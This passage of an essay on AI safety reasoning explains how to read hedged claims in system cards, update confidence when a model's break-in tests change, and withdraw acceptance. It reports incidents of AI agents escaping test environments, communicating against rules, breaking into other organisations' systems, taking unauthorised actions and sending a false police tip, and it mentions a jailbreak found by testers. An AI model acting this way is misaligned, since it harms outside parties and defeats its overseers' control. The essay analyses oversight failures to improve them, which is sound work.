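| "show", "find" | Reporting a result | Belief in that result, but not yet in anything broader |
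| "believe", "judge" | Giving an opinion | Belief, if the writer's reasons are good |
| "have no evidence" | Reporting a search | Belief that the thing is absent, if the search would probably have found it |
| "assume", "lean on" | Adopting a premise | A working assumption for the stated purpose |
| "cannot rule out" | Leaving a possibility open | A reason to act as a precaution, if the possible harm is serious |
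| "treat as", "approve" | Announcing a decision | Knowledge that somebody chose to act, for reasons given elsewhere |

Permitting a model takes more evidence than restricting it, so "cannot rule out" can justify adding a filter but not releasing a powerful model without one. It also helps to find out who made the judgment, since a sentence like "The model was determined to be below the threshold" leaves out who decided this and how sure they were.

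Here is the method applied to three passages.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2-Codex states that the model "does not reach High capability on cybersecurity." The claim is unhedged, so it invites belief, which OpenAI needed to release the model without the safeguards for High capability. But OpenAI later explained that the model had fallen short on consistency. On the test OpenAI uses for consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%, and GPT-5.3-Codex, which passed, scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so if it tested both models the same way, they differed by about 3 runs out of 102. Readers would have known much better how far to rely on the claim if OpenAI had written that the model fell just short on one test.

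Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* interprets its trial with novices by saying, "That gives us some confidence there was not a large effect." "Some confidence" is a modest belief about novices using the models of mid-2025. A researcher could reasonably use it as a working assumption when deciding how large the next trial should be. Anyone deciding whether to remove the biology filters from a new model needs a stronger claim, and one about that model.

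OpenAI wrote "We believe this risk to be sufficiently minimized" about the chance that somebody discovers a new universal jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex after release. "Believe" refers to how large the risk is, while "sufficiently" reports a decision that it is small enough. One of OpenAI's main reasons for the belief is that such jailbreaks will be hard to find. Yet the UK's AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours, and it worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests when the testers allowed 200 tries at each. That reason therefore deserves little weight. The release may still have been right, but that depends mostly on how well OpenAI's other reasons hold up, which are that it can detect misuse by account and repair new faults quickly.

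The method can show that a sentence is too weak to support a decision, but not that it is false. It also works only for people who read the report. Anyone who read the Nimrod documents could have seen the word "Open" in them.

### Whether careful wording lets companies off

Some people will object that such careful wording mainly helps companies avoid commitment. A company can truthfully write "we have no evidence" however little it looked, and no later event can prove "we cannot rule it out" wrong. On this view, the public should instead demand a plain statement that the model is safe and hold the company to it.

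The dispute Nolan reported gives the objection some support. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required for a model with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model also had long-range autonomy. It explained this in the system card published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, had read the relevant documents and answered that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". A company is less constrained by a commitment if it can decide what the commitment meant when the time comes to keep it.

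But the Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had written down a specific condition. A promise merely to release its models safely would have been too vague to compare with what OpenAI did. The comparison matters legally because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, points out that the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. OpenAI could therefore have clarified the wording before the release and avoided most of the argument. The state attorney general's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating.

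The answer to evasive wording is to ask for more precision. A company that writes "cannot rule out" should give a rough probability and name the test that would settle the question. M's company could write: "We treat M as below our threshold because it failed all 300 attempts. We will run 300 more with a longer time limit by the end of March, and if M succeeds in any of them, we will apply the stronger safeguards within a week." In April, an auditor could check whether the company had done what it said. She couldn't check "M is safe" in the same way, because the company could decide afterwards what "safe" meant.

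## Withdrawing acceptance when the evidence changes

Suppose M's engineers run 50 new attempts on the test network before March, with better prompts and more time for M. M breaks in on one of them. The engineer who believed the claim about M, the researcher who assumed it and the director who acted on it all learn this on the same morning.

The engineer should change her confidence at once, by as much as the evidence warrants. The researcher should check whether the success meets the condition he set for dropping his assumption. If it does, he has to find and recheck everything he built on that assumption. The director should work out whether the trial is still worth its risks, and she may reasonably leave it running.

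### One success in 50 attempts

Read strictly, the company's claim survives, because it covers only the tested prompts and time limit. But the engineer's 0.856 was her confidence in the broader claim that people rely on, that M's success rate stays below 1% even when somebody draws out its best performance. To update it, she makes three assumptions:

- The attempts are independent.
- If the original test was sound, the better prompts made no difference, so all 350 attempts measure the same success rate.
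- If the original test was unsound, its 300 failures are no guide to M's best performance, and M's true rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 1% and 10%.

She then works out how probable exactly one success in 50 would be in each case, averaging over the rates that the case allows.

| Case | Confidence before | Chance of exactly one success in 50 | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test sound, rate below 1% | 0.856 | 0.112 | 0.74 |
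| Test sound, rate 1% or more | 0.044 | 0.337 | 0.11 |
| Test unsound | 0.100 | 0.191 | 0.15 |

She calculates each number in the last column by multiplying the two numbers before it and dividing the result by the sum of these products across all three rows. Her confidence in the claim falls from 0.856 to 0.74, or from odds of about six to one to a little under three to one.

The third assumption matters a good deal. If an unsound test could have hidden any success rate from 1% to 100%, her confidence would fall only slightly, to 0.85, because a very capable M would have succeeded far more than once in 50 attempts.

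She could learn more by reading the log of the successful attempt. If it shows that M needed more time than the old limit allowed, the original test was unsound and she has to set aside its 300 failures. If she then starts again with every rate from 0 to 10% equally likely, she can be only about 0.10 confident after one success in 50 attempts that M's rate is below 1%. If she concludes from the log that the original test was sound, her confidence becomes 0.87, slightly higher than before M succeeded.

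### Keeping or dropping an assumption, and reversing an action

The labelling researcher can carry on, because he runs M with the original prompts and tools, and none of the reasons to stop listed in his record of assumptions has occurred. He should still warn the team that uses his program to count break-ins by M's successor, since the successor may get the better prompts. If a later sample reached his limit of three break-ins and further reading confirmed the problem, he would have to recheck all 5,000 labels and retrain the program.

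The company needed a confidence of 0.80 to use M internally, and the engineer's confidence is now 0.74. At 0.74, internal use is worthwhile only if the harm from a false claim would be less than about 2.8 times the benefit from a true one. The company had estimated the harm at four times the benefit, so it should stop using M internally or find a way to limit the harm.

The director started at odds of two to one. The new result is about half as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so if her doubts are divided in the same proportions as the engineer's, her odds fall to roughly even. The trial now makes sense only if the possible loss is no bigger than the gain. She also has to count the disruption that stopping would cause. There would have been none before the trial began, but some of the twenty customers may since have reorganised their work around M.

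If the company had published M's weights, the director could not undo the release. The engineer could still lower her confidence and the researcher could still correct his labels, but everyone who had downloaded M would keep it. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of a model with downloadable weights to run extra safety tests. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* attributes the delay to the fact that nobody can retract the weights after release. A developer therefore has to look for evidence that a model is unsafe before publishing its weights.

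### The environment that OpenAI trusted

The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows how acceptance can outlast the evidence for it. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its benchmarks ran in a "highly isolated environment". The company had acted on that claim by running the models there with reduced safeguards.

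Evidence against the claim had reached the company weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was communicating in a way its testers hadn't allowed, and that agents had reached the internet against the rules. A single case of an agent reaching the internet refutes the claim that an environment keeps models offline, just as one break-in proves that M can break in. Anyone who knew of such a case should have stopped believing the claim that day. But the leaders who handled the later security problem didn't know how much the agents had been communicating or why it mattered.

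OpenAI had further chances to reconsider. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. The security team made repairs, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July agents were online again, and within four days they had broken into Hugging Face.

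After the repairs, OpenAI needed new evidence that the environment was secure. Fixing the known gaps wasn't enough evidence, because the models had found those gaps themselves and might find others.

An evaluation like this is safe only if a model gives up on tasks it can't solve, and this second assumption failed. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident came from those 198.

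OpenAI began stopping the runs only after another alert on 19 July, and two days later it announced its part in the incident. It deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible. It also stopped its most advanced models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and examined each job separately before letting it resume. Many projects had relied on the same isolation, so dropping the assumption that it held meant rechecking all of them. A month later, a significant number of the jobs involving Astra were still waiting to resume.

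OpenAI also now expects staff to pause an activity when its monitoring reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, staff had let a run continue because they saw no need to stop it.

Under the rule for acting on a report, staff who think an alert has only a 10% chance of being real should still pause the run if an escape would do more than nine times as much harm as an unnecessary stoppage.

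### The September pause

The repairs and new rules didn't prevent another failure. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company had also disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without authorisation. OpenAI said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards."

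That condition was too vague for outsiders to check because it didn't specify the safeguards or how confident OpenAI had to be. When training restarted on 1 October, outsiders could see that the company was satisfied, but they couldn't judge whether its confidence was justified.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published later, on 23 October, describes moving training and evaluation to offline environments and having the company's strongest models attack the new boundaries. The attacks uncovered new routes to the internet, so the tests were at least hard enough to find faults. Taking the environment offline is also better than repairing a guarded connection again, because it leaves less to guard.

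During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar." The public didn't have the model yet, so OpenAI could change its mind far more easily than if it had needed to recall the model.

### Anthropic's searches

Anthropic had trusted a similar claim in some cybersecurity evaluations built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had got into other organisations' real systems.

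Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts in which Claude also had access. Staff found these in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic had searched only where it thought isolation might have failed, so the search was subject to the same mistaken beliefs about isolation that it was investigating.

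Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the four known incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four is some evidence that the search works. If it had only a 47% chance of catching each serious incident, it would find all four about one time in twenty, so the true rate is probably higher. But a rate of 60% would fit the result quite well, and the searchers already knew what these four incidents looked like.

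*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company paused some training, external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests of those models. Anthropic disclosed the pauses less than two weeks after Axios reported that the company was confident in its guardrails.

The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, had deliberately given models internet access in its cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer provides internet access by default.

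On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour. Claude had run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and obtained restricted data, all without permission. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension is easy to defend because the next case could do more harm and Anthropic can restore access once it has better evidence.

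In one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the incident went unreported for two months. The tip was marked as spam, but Fortune reported that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A company can't revise its view of a model based on transcripts nobody has read, so when it accepts a claim about the model's behaviour, it should decide how often somebody will check them, as well as what would count as evidence against the claim.

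### Setting the conditions in advance

People find it hard to withdraw acceptance mid-project, so companies do better to set the conditions for withdrawal beforehand. The simplest condition is an expiry date, such as the six months in M's case. It forces a new review even if nobody has found a problem, since they may not have been looking for one.

Another condition is retesting after a set gain in ability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes evaluations before release, during training and after release. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for new tests at least every doubling of "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed a fourfold increase between tests. If a dangerous ability developed fully over a threefold increase, it could go from absent to complete between tests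 at every fourfold increase, but tests at every doubling would catch it partway.

M's weights stayed the same while its prompts improved, so no rule based on training compute would have caught the change. The company could instead give M a short set of easier intrusion tasks each month, with the latest tools and prompts, and repeat the full test whenever M's score rises by ten percentage points.

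A safety case should also name the events that void it, such as a change in the operational context that Buhl and colleagues tie it to. A break-in by M is another candidate, but permanently voiding the case after one success would be too strict. If M's true success rate were 1 in 200, the claim would be correct, but M would still have about a 22% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. A success should suspend acceptance until somebody has read the log and updated the figures.

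Finally, a company needs a way to pause everything that depends on a failed claim. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system behind the company's 35-second halt, which connects all the jobs running models for research. If the system fails, the models' output stops. This is safer than letting the output continue, though it will sometimes interrupt harmless work.

The companies' rules and recent practice differ on each of these.

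| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry or renewal | Its September guidelines call for safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues | Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires a new risk report every three to six months |
| New tests for a more capable model | A review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release | A system card with each new model |
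| Events that end or suspend acceptance | A new problem, such as a security flaw, that could invalidate the safety case | An aggressive attempt to leave a test environment, or unexpected internet access, ends the task and alerts a person |
| Pausing dependent work | The guidelines require a plan to pause every affected run | After incidents, it paused cyber evaluations and later suspended live internet access |

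OpenAI ties the renewal of acceptance to training runs, while Anthropic issues risk reports on a fixed schedule. A fixed schedule is useful when there are no warning signs to prompt a review, but it can be slow. In 25 days, OpenAI went from being unable to rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold to believing that it had. That whole change could have happened between two quarterly reports.

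Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that blocks such an action before it takes effect. This protects against the immediate harm, but after the task ends, somebody still has to trace whether other evaluations rely on the same faulty environment. OpenAI's guidelines would require similar tracing for training runs.

### Whether stopping later is too late

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues against a system in which companies carry on until auditors find a safety case unconvincing. Such a system resembles driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may work less well than the driver expects. A company's work can also cause harm before it releases anything, for example if somebody steals its research. Since nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a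 dangerously capable model is safe, Westover expects commercial pressure to get weak cases approved.

The Hugging Face incident supports the worry about pressure and poor judgement more than the worry about speed. OpenAI's staff saw the first signs about six weeks before the break-in, so they had plenty of time to stop the evaluations. But there might be less warning with a more capable model, and a plan for withdrawing acceptance doesn't help if the first clear evidence is the disaster itself.

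Westover also points out that other companies and governments have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas slowing down now shows that a company is serious. Anthropic has taken a small step of this kind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the company delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks because it wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had. He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

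A company can therefore withdraw from an action without losing confidence in any claim, by raising the confidence it requires. If M's company had raised its threshold for internal use from 0.80 to 0.90, the engineer's original confidence of 0.856 would have been too low, and the company would have kept M out of use even before anyone ran the 50 new attempts.
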